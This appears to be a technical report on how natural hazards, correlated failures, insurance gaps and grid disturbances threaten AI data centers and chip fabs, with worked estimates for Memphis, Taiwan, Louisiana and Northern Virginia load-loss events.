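They also found that correlation can reverse the ranking of two designs. One splits a file into 16 pieces, any 8 of which can rebuild it, and the other keeps four full copies. The split file was about 30 times less likely to be unavailable than the copied one when failures were independent, but about 100 times more likely with the recorded failures. A rough calculation shows why. An event that knocks out a random half of all machines destroys more than 8 of the 16 pieces 40 percent of the time, but all four copies only 6 percent of the time. An AI service that needs half of its sites running resembles the split file, and one that can run from any single site resembles the four copies.

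### Discs and lines on a map

Most physical causes of failure have a location, but the beta factor does not include geography. In *Assessing the Vulnerability of the Fiber Infrastructure to Disasters*, Neumayer, Zussman and colleagues (2011) included it by mapping a major US provider's fiber-optic network as points joined by straight lines and placing a shape on the map to represent a disaster. They used a disc for an event such as an electromagnetic pulse and a line segment for a tornado, and removed every link the shape touched. They then searched for the placement that did the most damage, measured for instance by the capacity of the severed links or by the share of city pairs that could still communicate.

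Only a limited number of disc positions need testing to find the worst case. Any worst-case disc can be moved until moving it further would spare a link it severs. It still severs every link it did before, and its edge now touches particular links at single points. For any two links that are not parallel, at most 20 discs of a given size touch both in this way. A computer can test all of these, plus a few special cases, and keep the worst.

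A line about 120 miles (190 km) long severed the most capacity in densely wired areas, such as Florida, New York and the area around Dallas. It disconnected the most city pairs when it crossed a corner of the network, such as the southern tip of Texas or New England. For traffic between Los Angeles and New York, the most damaging discs, 120 miles in radius, lay just outside the two cities, but the sparse network in the Southwest was also vulnerable. Neumayer and colleagues gave every link the same capacity and mapped only one company's fiber, so these places are examples rather than a ranking of American weak points.

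The same search is easier for data centers because they can be treated as points. Any disc that covers at least two sites can be moved, while still covering the same sites, until two of them lie on its edge. For each pair of sites, at most two discs of a given size have both on the edge, so the 39 sites in the June table give fewer than 1,500 discs to check. The clusters described above suggest the outcome. A disc with a radius of 100 km around Columbus covers 17 percent of the listed computing power, and one with a radius of 250 km that also includes New Carlisle covers about a quarter. The search finds the worst case but does not estimate its probability, and seismologists would not expect a great earthquake in central Ohio.

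Later work added the probabilities. *Mapping Network States Using Connectivity Queries* (2020) assigns a probability to each disaster scenario in a list. Within a scenario, a link's chance of failing depends on its distance from the epicenter and on its construction and condition. Links fail independently within a scenario, but their failures are correlated overall. Suppose an earthquake has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and, if it happens, would independently knock out each of two data centers with probability one half. Each data center then has a 0.5 percent chance of failing in a year. Multiplying those two figures gives 1 in 40,000 for losing both, but the true chance is 1% × ½ × ½, or 1 in 400.

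### Separation distance and hazard footprint

The disc model also gives a beta factor for any distance. Suppose that an event disables everything within a radius *r* and is equally likely to strike anywhere. If it has hit one site, its center lies within *r* of that site. It also hits a second site, at distance *d*, if the center lies in the overlap of two circles of radius *r* drawn around the two sites. The chance of this is the overlap's area divided by the area of one circle:

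β = (2/π)(arccos *x* − *x*√(1 − *x*²)), where *x* = *d*/2*r*

Once *d* exceeds 2*r*, β is zero.

| Distance between sites | Radius under 0.1 km (building fire) | Radius 10 km (chemical release) | Radius 100 km (great earthquake) | Radius 1,000 km (solar storm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0 | 94% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10 km | 0 | 39% | 94% | 99% |
| 100 km | 0 | 0 | 39% | 94% |
| 500 km | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69% |

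No single distance between sites protects them from every hazard. A fire rarely spreads more than tens of meters beyond its building, earthquake damage can reach tens to hundreds of kilometers, and a severe solar storm can disturb power grids across a continent. These distances are approximate.

Cloud companies space their sites to protect against the smaller hazards. Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* gives much the same spacing as Amazon's and says only that "local outages or weather" are less likely to affect more than one zone. Peter DeSantis, an Amazon infrastructure executive, argued in DatacenterDynamics' *AWS infrastructure SVP criticizes how Azure and Google Cloud define availability regions* that "after a handful of miles, there are diminishing returns". DeSantis is right about fires and most tornadoes, but larger hazards make much longer distances useful. The first few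 kilometers keep one fire from reaching both sites, the next hundred add little, and the benefit grows again once the distance approaches the width of an earthquake zone or a storm.

Placing zones farther apart need not add much delay, which is the other reason for keeping them close. In *Latency Versus Survivability in Geo-Distributed Data Center Design*, Couto, Secci and colleagues (2015) simulated data centers spread over a wide network in which delays could reach 33 milliseconds. They could keep 80 percent of the servers available after a failure with a worst-case delay under 4 milliseconds. Delay became a serious problem only when they required much higher survival. A 4-millisecond delay is too long for some databases but trivial for a chatbot that takes seconds to answer.

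The area a disaster damages is seldom circular. Two sites on the same river can flood together even if they are far enough apart to seem safe under a circular model, and a fault can rupture along hundreds of kilometers without damaging towns 50 km to the side. Distance alone gives little protection against an attacker, who chooses which sites to hit, as the loss of two of the UAE's three zones showed.

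American financial regulators faced the same problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They first suggested that firms put backup sites hundreds of miles from their main offices. WatersTechnology's *US Agencies' Paper Focuses on Back Office* reports that they then backed away from that guideline. In their final paper, they asked instead that a backup site not rely on the same transport, telecommunications, water and power as the main one. This is a better test than distance, but it is much harder to check.

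### Estimating β from rare events

All of these models need an estimate of how often sites fail together, but few such events are on record. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, work through a system of four redundant parts with 36 recorded failures. One part failed in 35 of them, and two parts failed together in the remaining one. The estimated share of failures that hit all four parts depends mostly on what the engineer assumes before looking at the data. A starting assumption of 0.5 percent gives an estimate of 0.1 percent after the 36 observations. Assuming instead that failures of one, two, three or four parts are equally likely gives 2.5 percent, more than twenty times as much. Troffaes and colleagues call this spread "somewhat alarming" and recommend reporting an upper and a lower bound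 instead of a single value.

A record without joint failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Two regions with a 14 percent chance of failing together each year would still have about a 5 percent chance of going twenty years without a joint failure. Large-scale cloud computing is only about twenty years old, and most of the big AI campuses have been running for less than three years.

Sites can share causes of failure that do not appear on a map of their locations. A campus with its own gas turbines depends less on the grid, but it may draw on the same pipeline as another campus 300 km away. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, gas shortages shut down power plants while power cuts stopped equipment that gas producers needed, so two supplies that looked separate failed together. If an operator manages every site with the same program, one faulty update can disable them all.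 Such a fault can turn a regional loss into a global one if it appears only when the program tries to move work away from a failed region.

Data centers that fail for unrelated reasons can still be down at the same time if they rely on the same supplier for spare parts. Two sites may lose their main transformers months apart, for example, and both be waiting for replacements from the same manufacturer. The one-in-a-billion figure for three independent sites was calculated for repairs that take a week. If repairs take a year, it rises to at least one in a million.

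The estimate should include the chance that the sites are not independent. Suppose an analyst is 99 percent sure that three sites are independent, and thinks that otherwise β is 10 percent. The chance of losing all three in a year is then 0.99 × 1 in 1,000,000 plus 0.01 × 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 91,000. This is eleven times the figure for independent sites, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent chance that they are not independent.

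## Models of earthquakes, storms and solar storms at AI sites

Placing a disc at random on a map assumes that every place is equally dangerous. Insurers instead use catastrophe models, which start from where and how often earthquakes and storms occur. Public agencies have published much of the information needed to build such a model for AI sites. The largest gap is information on how well the buildings and equipment would withstand these events.

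### How a catastrophe model works

The modeler begins with an event catalog, a list of thousands of possible earthquakes or storms, each with a place, a size and a yearly rate. The historical record contains too few events, so modelers simulate most of the catalog from what is known about faults or weather. The model then calculates each event's intensity at every site. For an earthquake, this is usually ground acceleration, which depends on magnitude, distance and soil. A damage curve converts intensity into the share of a building's value that the owner would lose. The model adds the losses across all sites to get a total for each event.

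If event *j* occurs λⱼ times a year and causes a loss *Lⱼ*, then:

average yearly loss = Σ λⱼ*Lⱼ*

chance of an event costing more than *x* in a year = 1 − exp(−Σ λⱼ), counting only events with *Lⱼ* > *x*

An earthquake that occurs once in 500 years and would destroy a $20 billion campus adds $40 million to the average yearly loss. Calculating the second formula for many values of *x* gives the loss distribution. Insurers use this distribution to find a probable maximum loss, such as the loss with a 1-in-250 chance of being exceeded in a year. The model needs no beta factor for shared hazards because each simulated event strikes every site within its footprint.

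The damage curve is the weak point in models of AI data centers. Insurers fit these curves to past claims. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) notes that few of the new large facilities are fully running, so there are few claims to learn from. Estimating lost AI capacity also requires a curve relating damage to downtime, because a burst coolant pipe can stop a hall of chips that would keep running with a cracked wall.

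### Memphis and the New Madrid seismic zone

SpaceXAI's two Memphis data centers are a good worked example because they are large, close together and near a well-studied fault system. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Adding the 1,475,000 at Colossus 2 brings the Memphis total to 1.76 million, or 4.4 percent of a world total of 40 million. Because Epoch AI's coverage is uncertain, the share could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

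The New Madrid seismic zone runs under the Mississippi valley, mostly north of Memphis. In the winter of 1811–12 it produced a series of earthquakes, probably of magnitude 7.5 to 8.0, though some later estimates are lower. The US Geological Survey and the University of Memphis estimate a 7 to 10 percent chance of a repeat within 50 years, and a 25 to 40 percent chance of any earthquake of magnitude 6.0 or more. If the risk is the same every year, the annual chances are 0.15 to 0.21 percent for a repeat and 0.6 to 1.0 percent for magnitude 6.0 or more.

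Many magnitude 6 earthquakes would be too far up the valley to do much harm in Memphis. But USGS's *Memphis Earthquake Hazard Mapping Project* also notes that seismic waves do damage over a wider area around Memphis than in the western United States. For a magnitude 6.2 earthquake at the southern end of the zone, USGS modeled shaking in Memphis between levels VII and VIII on the Modified Mercalli scale, which rates shaking by its effects. At level VII, damage is negligible in well-designed buildings and considerable in badly designed ones.

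A separate USGS forecast for 2016 gave a 1 to 5 percent chance of earthquake damage within the year along part of the Mississippi, according to Memphis Flyer. The forecast counted light damage such as cracked plaster, so it is consistent with the lower odds of a serious earthquake.

Much less is public about the buildings. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory, according to Measured AI's report *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Electrolux (2012) announced in October 2012 that the plant was 80 percent complete, just as Memphis was replacing its building code. The State of Tennessee's *Memphis/Shelby County Exempt Jurisdiction Audit* (2009) had found the city enforcing the seismic rules of a 1999 code with local changes. Some local engineers wanted to keep those rules. Tomasello's *Building Code Seismic Safety Provisions* (2010) objected that the newer code would apply California-level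 hazard to a county where no building had ever collapsed in an earthquake.

The factory may still be strong. Charlier (2012), in *New code rules rattle Memphis, Shelby home builders*, reported that commercial buildings had already faced stringent seismic standards for several years and that the new code would change little for them. Electrolux may also have built beyond the legal minimum. But building codes mainly aim to keep people alive, and a data center's cooling can fail even if the building stays standing. The factory's industrial park lies on low ground beside the Mississippi, where strong shaking can make loose, wet sand behave like a liquid. Colossus 2 is in another converted building, which xAI bought in March 2025. No seismic assessment of either site appears to be public.

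Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes a gas plant in Southaven, just across the Mississippi state line, that powers one of the Memphis data centers. By July regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there. The turbines protect the data center from some grid failures, but an earthquake could damage them, their gas pipeline and the chips together.

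The table combines the USGS odds with deliberately wide guesses about how likely each kind of earthquake is to stop both sites for months.

| Earthquake | Yearly chance | Assumed chance that it stops both sites for months | Yearly chance of a long outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of 1811–12 | 0.15–0.21% | 50–90% | 0.07–0.19% |
| Other, magnitude 6.0 or more | 0.43–0.81% | 2–20% | 0.01–0.16% |
| Total | | | 0.08–0.35% |

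The yearly chance of a months-long outage at Memphis is therefore between 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 290. If each such outage lasted a year, the long-run average loss would be 0.004 to 0.015 percent of the world's AI capacity. That is very little for the world, but a company that depended on Memphis would face a 1 to 3 percent chance per decade of losing its main site for months. Most of the uncertainty comes from the third column, so a structural survey of two buildings would narrow the range more than better seismology.

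### Taiwan's science parks

Earthquake hazard is much higher where the chips are made. Swiss Re Institute's *Time to build* (2026) places 88 percent of Taiwan's fabs in zones of extreme seismic risk or worse. Hsinchu's science park lies beside two active faults. The Chelungpu fault, which ruptured for about 100 km in the magnitude 7.6 earthquake of 1999, runs along the eastern side of Taichung. The Hsinhua fault, which last ruptured in 1946, is a few kilometers from Tainan's science park.

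Taiwan's strongest recent earthquake, a magnitude 7.4 in April 2024, struck near Hualien on the east coast, across a mountain range from the fabs. Swiss Re Institute warns that a stronger one farther west could cause substantial losses despite the fabs' strict construction standards. Smaller earthquakes have struck closer to the fabs, in the hills inland from Tainan, including a magnitude 6.4 in 2016 and a 6.0 in 2025.

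Taiwan's building code gives a rough official probability of strong shaking. It requires ordinary buildings to withstand shaking that has a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about 0.2 percent a year. If the Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan parks faced independent earthquakes, shaking would exceed that level at one of them about once in 160 years. Production would stop more often than that, because chipmaking tools have halted at much weaker shaking in past earthquakes. The odds of losing a fab for a year depend on how strong each building is and how its owner has anchored the tools, and TSMC does not publish enough detail for an outsider to calculate them.

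The Hsinchu and Tainan parks are almost 200 km apart, so one earthquake is unlikely to severely damage both. But Tainan makes most current AI processors, so an earthquake there alone could cause most of the harm that losing both parks would.

### Hurricanes and floods in Louisiana

Meta is building its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, in northeastern Louisiana. Epoch AI's June table shows no working AI chips at the site but projects 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028. If the world's capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, that would be about 3 percent of the total.

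Louisiana's coast is among the most hurricane-prone in the United States. In the National Hurricane Center's historical record, a hurricane passes within about 90 km of a typical point there roughly once a decade. Meta's Hyperion site is about 300 km inland, where storm surge, the worst coastal hazard, can't reach it. Most hurricanes also weaken considerably before they get that far.

Hyperion's power supply is more exposed. One of the three gas plants that Louisiana regulators approved for the project in 2025 is at Waterford, near New Orleans. Hurricane Ida knocked out all eight transmission lines into New Orleans in 2021. The other two plants are close to the campus, so a repeat of Ida would probably cut off only part of Hyperion's supply.

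River flooding is the main concern inland. In its *Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk and Resilience* (2026), the climate-risk firm XDI classed four of 12 planned Louisiana data centers as high risk, mainly because of river flooding. None remained in that class when XDI assumed stronger construction. The report does not name the sites, so it is unclear whether Hyperion is among the four.

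Floods can also disrupt data centers that stay dry. According to First Street's *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026), the Texas floods of 2025 damaged substations and blocked roads, so data centers ran on diesel for longer while repair crews struggled to reach them. First Street names no data center that shut down, so the episode is better evidence that floods strain data centers than that they take computing capacity offline.

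### Tornadoes and hail in Texas and the Midwest

Swiss Re compared county data on existing and planned US data centers with storm records. It found that more than a quarter of capacity could be in places with at least three days of large hail a year, and about 40 percent in places with at least three days a year of tornadoes rated EF1 or stronger. EF1 is the second-lowest of six tornado grades, with winds that can strip a roof.

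The tornado figure counts tornadoes over a wide area, not hits on a building. The United States has around 500 tornadoes of EF1 or stronger a year, most of them within about 4 million square kilometers east of the Rockies. If each travels 8 km on the ground, a rough estimate of the chance that one crosses a campus 1.5 km wide is 500 × 8 × 1.5 / 4,000,000, or about 1 in 670 a year. Across forty such campuses, that would mean one hit every 17 years on average. Most hits would damage roofs and outdoor cooling units, and only the rare violent tornado would level buildings.

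Swiss Re points out that a single tornado can hit several buildings on the same campus, while insurers usually estimate a site's maximum loss by assuming damage to one building or part of one. Hail covers more ground and is much more common. Data centers tend to have large, nearly flat roofs with many openings for pipes and cables, and hail damage can let water reach moisture-sensitive equipment below. Hail can also damage outdoor cooling units. Swiss Re's figures include planned projects, many of which may never be built.

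### Heat, drought and wildfire

Heat usually reduces a data center's computing capacity without destroying equipment. In July 2022, when temperatures in Britain passed 40°C for the first time, cooling systems failed at Google and Oracle data centers in London, and both companies had outages. First Street attributes the outages to heat beyond the cooling systems' design limits. An operator can often avoid a shutdown by running fewer chips, losing only part of its capacity for a few hot afternoons. But a heat wave can cover several states at once and push up electricity demand in all of them.

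Drought matters most to sites that cool by evaporating water. Fortune (2026) cites a Guardian analysis in which 517 of 809 planned US data centers were in areas that had been under drought warnings in the past year. One year's warnings are a poor measure of long-term risk, and many new AI sites need little fresh water because they recirculate coolant in closed loops.

XDI lists forest fire as the main hazard for planned data centers in Oklahoma, Missouri, Oregon and Washington. It classed 21 percent of 62 sites in Missouri as high risk, but only 3 percent would be high risk with stronger construction.

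The largest American AI sites are outside some hazard zones. Epoch AI's June table lists no site in California or Florida, and Ohio, which has the biggest cluster, doesn't face great earthquakes or hurricane landfalls. Developers probably chose these locations more for cheap land and available power than out of caution. The search for power also led xAI to Memphis, which is near the New Madrid seismic zone.

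### Geomagnetic storms

A geomagnetic storm is the natural hazard most likely to disturb many grids at once. It begins when a cloud of magnetized gas from the sun strikes the Earth's magnetic field. The field fluctuates, which induces a voltage in the ground. The resulting current flows easily through long transmission lines, which connect to the ground through transformers at each end.

Grids carry alternating current, which completes 50 or 60 cycles a second. The storm's current changes over minutes, so it acts on a transformer like a steady current in one direction. During half of each cycle, it pushes the magnetic field in the transformer's iron core past what the core can hold. The excess field leaks into surrounding metal and heats it, which can damage the transformer's insulation. The overloaded core also draws large amounts of reactive power, which the grid needs to maintain its voltage,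 and distorts the current, which can trip protective equipment. The voltage can then collapse across a region. Quebec's grid collapsed this way in about 90 seconds in March 1989, and six million people lost power for around nine hours.

Experts disagree over whether an extreme solar storm would mainly cause such a collapse or also destroy many transformers. AI sites with enough backup power could run for nine hours without the grid, but Swiss Re Institute reports waits of several years for new high-voltage transformers in the United States.

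The best-known high estimate is from 2010, when John Kappenman of the consultancy Metatech, working for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, estimated that an extreme solar storm would put more than 300 of the largest American transformers at risk of permanent damage. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, doubted this worst case in 2011. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, concluded in 2012 that the most likely worst outcome was voltage collapse. It argued that the strongest currents last only minutes, too short to overheat most transformers, and that a collapse would itself disconnect the transformers. Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering estimated in 2013 that an extreme solar storm would damage about 13 transformers in Great Britain.

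Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how long a transformer can tolerate a given current. Kappenman counted any transformer exposed to more than 90 amps per phase as at risk, however brief the exposure. The shorter list seems more credible, because it accounts for how long the heating lasts and because the storms of 1989 and 2003 damaged only a few transformers. The storm of May 2024, the strongest in two decades, caused no major blackout. But none of these storms matched the Carrington event of 1859, the usual benchmark for an extreme storm. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since the utilities that fund NERC would pay for protective equipment and Kappenman worked as a consultant on storm risk.

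The odds of another Carrington event are also in dispute. In 2012, the physicist Pete Riley estimated the odds at 12 percent per decade. In 2019, David Moriña and colleagues used a different statistical method and estimated 0.46 to 1.88 percent per decade. Both estimates had to be extrapolated from smaller storms.

Local rock strongly affects where the currents flow. Jeffrey Love and colleagues at USGS calculated in 2018 that the peak ground voltage expected once a century ranged from 0.04 volts per kilometer at a site in southern Pennsylvania to 24 at one in central Virginia. Data centers a few hundred kilometers apart could therefore face very different currents from the same storm. NERC makes utilities test their grids against a once-a-century storm of 8 volts per kilometer, a figure averaged over a wide area and adjusted for latitude and local rock.

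In *Solar Superstorms* (2021), Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, examined how a severe solar storm would affect the internet. Optical fiber is immune because it carries light, but undersea cables need powered repeaters every 50 to 150 km to boost the signal, and one failed repeater can disable a cable. If each of 100 repeaters has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the probability that the cable keeps working is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Without measured failure rates, Jyothi tried a range of values, with higher ones for cables nearer the poles. In the model, links between the United States and Europe were among the most vulnerable, while Singapore kept many of its connections. Losing the cables would leave AI chips intact but cut them off from users overseas.

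Jorge Castellanos and colleagues at Google later measured the voltage on four transoceanic cables during solar storms. They concluded in *Solar Storms and Submarine Internet Cables* (2022) that even a once-a-century storm was unlikely to damage the cables. Google owns such cables and so has an interest in the answer, but its engineers used measurements for what Jyothi had to assume. Their result makes the power grid a greater worry than the cables. Forecasters usually see a solar eruption at least half a day before it reaches Earth, which would give operators time to save checkpoints and fill fuel tanks.

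### Climate-risk scores for data centers

Several firms now score data centers for weather and climate hazards, and their rankings differ. XDI's 2025 study rated 6.25 percent of nearly 9,000 existing and planned data centers as high risk, according to The Week's *Global data centres face climate risks, UP most at risk in India* (2025). XDI's 2026 study covered only planned sites and rated 154 of 2,595 (5.9 percent) as high risk. High risk means expected yearly damage of at least 1 percent of the building's replacement cost, equivalent to rebuilding it once a century.

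These scores leave out much of what matters for AI capacity. XDI does not count damage to servers, which can be worth more than the building, or the risk from earthquakes, tornadoes and hail. Because most designs are not public, it assumes standard types of building. With stronger construction, the share of planned US sites at high risk falls from 4 percent to 1 percent. State rankings also rest on small numbers of sites, and Oklahoma ranks second in the world with five of its eight sites at high risk.

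First Street scored 97 data center markets for flood, wind, wildfire, heat and drought. It ranks Virginia among the ten riskiest and Stockholm as the safest. Oslo is among its ten safest markets, and Helsinki scores well. But XDI rates 12 percent of planned data centers in both Norway and Finland as high risk, mostly from heavy rain that overwhelms drains. Both could be right, because First Street compares whole markets while XDI measures damage to individual buildings. The San Francisco Bay Area is among First Street's ten safest markets only because First Street does not score earthquakes.

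XDI also estimated how failures outside the data center, such as damaged power lines and roads, would affect a hypothetical portfolio of 138 real European sites. Including these failures raised the expected downtime tenfold, to nearly 2 percent of the year, or about a week at the average site. Such failures plausibly add downtime, but Virginia's operators reported only a few short outages to JLARC. European sites may have more downtime than Virginia's, but a difference that large is unlikely.

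XDI and First Street both sell risk analysis and published these studies themselves. Neither company's public report lists scores for individual sites, so the results are hard to check against later damage.

### Insured value and war exclusions

Insurers need to know how much property is in one place because they must be able to pay for its loss. Swiss Re Institute reports that many AI campuses would now cost more than $10 billion to replace and that the largest could cost $50 billion. It estimates that over 40 percent of current and planned US data center capacity is in Texas and Virginia, where sites are often only 10 to 20 miles apart.

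An insurer can hold more of this risk than it realizes. Swiss Re explains that owners often insure the building, the computing equipment and the power plant under separate programs, so one insurer may be exposed to the same campus through several policies. Tenants and suppliers may also hold policies that pay out after the same event.

Lenders want insurance for the full cost of construction, but insurers can offer only a fraction of that at competitive rates. Policies therefore tend to cover the probable maximum loss. Some recent projects have covered the rest with guarantees from companies such as Meta, Google and Nvidia, which leaves part of the extreme risk with the same firms that would be trying to replace the lost chips. Insurers also offer little cover for losses a business suffers when a supplier or utility fails, which is how a regional disaster would affect most AI customers.

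Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), forecasts $91 billion in data center premiums by 2030. Its conclusion that private markets can insure these sites suits its parent's business. The institute does not disclose how much Swiss Re itself could lose in any one cluster.

Standard property policies exclude war, so an owner who wants cover for strikes like those on Amazon's Gulf data centers must buy a separate political-violence policy. Swiss Re Institute mentions war exclusions only in connection with weapons factories. For terrorism, the US government shares insurers' losses under a program that caps total insured losses at $100 billion a year. Destroying two campuses of Hyperion's size could reach that cap.

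## Investigations of grid disturbances around data centers

Loose bolts caused the largest sudden disconnection of data centers that PJM has recorded. On July 22, 2026, a power line in Northern Virginia failed, and within two minutes data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts (MW) had disconnected from the grid. They switched to batteries and generators meant to keep the servers running. The immediate danger was to the grid, which suddenly had far more generation than demand, and so to everyone connected to it, including the data centers.

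### From a short circuit to a loss of demand

A fault is a short circuit, such as one caused by a broken conductor touching another wire. Current rushes into the fault, and the voltage drops for many kilometers around. Within a few hundredths of a second, breakers at both ends disconnect the line and the voltage recovers. Most faults are brief, such as those caused by lightning, so the breakers soon close again automatically to test the line. If the damage is permanent, the voltage dips again each time they close.

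Servers can shut down if they lose power for more than about 20 milliseconds, so data centers place an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the servers and the grid. The UPS switches to batteries or a flywheel as soon as it detects a voltage dip. According to NERC's *Incident Review* of the first big Virginia event, most battery systems return the servers to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. Flywheel systems start a diesel engine at once and typically keep using it until someone switches back to the grid by hand. Some data centers also follow what a NERC (2025) presentation calls "3 strikes you're out". They count the dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, switch to their generators until staff reconnect them to the grid.

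The counting rule makes sense for a single building, because repeated dips suggest a problem on the grid and the batteries hold only minutes of charge. But neighboring data centers detect the same dips, and those with similar settings disconnect from the grid at the same time. Engineers call the resulting drop in demand "load loss" and the ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance "ride-through."

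After a load loss, power plants briefly supply more energy than customers use. The surplus speeds up the plants' generators and raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz (Hz). Voltage also rises, because lines lose less voltage when they carry less current.

### Three events in Northern Virginia

The first event began at about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, when a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The fault and the attempts to restore the line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut voltage to 25 to 40 percent of normal. About 1,500 MW of demand disconnected, all of it from data centers. The Belfer Center's *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that 60 data centers were involved. NERC found that about 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after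 the first, and did not return for hours.

Spacing out the utility's attempts could be an inexpensive partial remedy. If no three dips had fallen within a minute, the usual counting rule would not have been triggered. NERC advises utilities to consider data centers when they set the delays between attempts. However, longer delays would keep some lines out of service longer after a passing fault.

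On February 17, 2025, another disturbance in the same utility's territory removed about 1,500 MW of load, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*.

The July 2026 event was more than twice as large. Wharton (2026), *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presents preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion, the local utility. A conductor's metal sleeve overheated, apparently because of improperly tightened bolts nearby, and the conductor pulled out. The breakers cleared the fault as designed, in two to three cycles of the grid's current (at most 50 milliseconds), then reclosed several times in an attempt to restore the line. Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW of load at 24 seconds after the fault and a further loss of 1,099 MW about a minute later.

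Published figures for the event range from 3 to 4 gigawatts (GW) because they measure different things.

| Demand lost | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| 2,970 MW | The first wave alone, or about 3 GW |
| 3,779 MW | The fall in demand across PJM, which PJM rounds to 3,800 MW |
| 3,869 MW | The fall in demand in Dominion's zone |
| 4,069 MW | The two waves added together |

PJM's 3,800 MW is the best single figure for the effect on its grid. The losses in the two waves add up to more, probably because some demand had returned before the second wave. The loss was about 22 percent of demand in Dominion's zone. It equaled 60 percent of the combined maximum demand of the two main data center clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, so a larger loss is possible there.

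PJM and Dominion attribute the second wave to high voltage caused by the first. Dominion's timeline allows another explanation, since the breakers tried twice more to restore the line, 15 and 10 seconds before that wave, and each attempt would have caused another dip. The cause matters because rules that cover only dips would not keep data centers connected if high voltage made them disconnect.

These events probably involved little AI capacity, because little of the AI computing power Epoch AI has located is in Virginia. In central Ohio, though, several large AI campuses near one another could respond to the same dip.

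### How close the grid came to a limit

Frequency stayed far from any dangerous level. It peaked at 60.047 Hz in 2024 and 60.092 Hz in 2026, while generators in the Eastern Interconnection are expected under NERC's standards to keep running continuously at up to 60.5 Hz. If frequency rises in proportion to lost demand, reaching 60.5 Hz would take a loss of roughly 16,000 to 21,000 MW. PJM now serves about 10,000 MW of data centers and other large computing sites, so losing all of them would not raise frequency that far, but it expects to add up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

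A smaller grid, such as the one in Texas, can absorb less sudden loss of load. ERCOT, which operates it, has calculated that losing more than about 2,600 MW at once could push the grid's frequency above 60.4 Hz, its planning limit. The July 2026 loss in Virginia was nearly 50% larger than that.

Voltage is the more immediate concern because it can rise sharply in one area while the wider grid is fine. In 2024 it reached 7 percent above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors, which raise voltage. NERC concluded that neither frequency nor voltage had threatened reliability. In 2026, automatic equipment and operators disconnected capacitors and connected reactors, which lower voltage, in less than four minutes. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required range in nine minutes, and NERC allows 30. Customers returned their demand to the grid within half an hour.

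Uptime Institute (2026), a data center research and certification firm, says that the 2024 event nearly caused a blackout, but NERC's finding is more credible because its investigators had the frequency and voltage records. Soon after the 2026 event, PJM reported no significant reliability impact, but when it proposed new rules in November, it described "serious threats" to the grid. The disturbances grew from 1,500 to 3,800 MW in 17 months, which is a better reason for concern than any claim of a near-blackout.

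### Ride-through rules and the operators' objections

Regulators began to act before the 2026 event. In May, NERC issued its highest-level alert after repeated losses of 1,000 MW or more, Quartz reports. On June 18, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission, ordered PJM to justify or change its rules for large customers. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026) quotes FERC's concern that PJM's tariff did not specify ride-through requirements. FERC sent orders about large customers to six grid operators in all.

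PJM filed its proposal on November 16. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), the rules would cover computing sites of 50 MW or more and take effect on January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before operating, while existing sites would have a year to comply.

*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) describes a September version of the proposal. A site must keep drawing its previous power while voltage remains in the normal operating range. During a short, deep dip it may draw less, but its demand must return to more than 90 percent of the earlier level within two seconds after voltage recovers. Batteries could therefore still power the servers during dips like those of 2024, but a data center that waited hours for someone to reconnect it would break the rule.

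Local utilities already have requirements for repeated dips, but they differ. Dominion requires its largest customers to ride through at least six attempts to restore a line. American Electric Power requires ride-through of at least two voltage excursions in a row, so a site could comply and still disconnect at the third dip. American Electric Power's utilities serve the areas around Meta's Prometheus and Amazon's New Carlisle campus, so PJM's broader rule could matter more for AI capacity there than in Virginia.

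National rules will take longer. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC also submitted a proposal to FERC in November. FERC had set a December 31 deadline for the first phase, which focuses on registering large computing sites, modeling them and sharing data. NERC plans to set minimum ride-through requirements in 2027.

In July 2026, Texas regulators approved ride-through rules that exempt many sites that were running, or whose owners had signed grid agreements, before November 14, 2025. This avoids expensive changes to finished buildings but leaves in place the equipment most likely to cause the next disturbance. The most important difference between these rules and PJM's is therefore that PJM's cover existing sites.

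The Data Center Coalition, a trade group that represents Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, opposed the Texas rules and challenged the grid operator's legal authority to impose them, according to Latitude Media. Its *NOGRR Comments* (2026), filed in March, objected to rapid implementation without more engineering work. Later comments on a related rule, also titled *NOGRR Comments* (2026), warned that projects already under way might need new equipment, changed controls and another round of testing, and asked Texas to apply new standards only to future projects.

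Some of these objections have a sound technical basis. In many buildings, the UPS protects the servers but not the cooling equipment. Uptime Institute warns that riding through voltage and frequency swings could damage the controls of mechanical and electrical equipment. It says a UPS large enough for the whole building would remove that risk.

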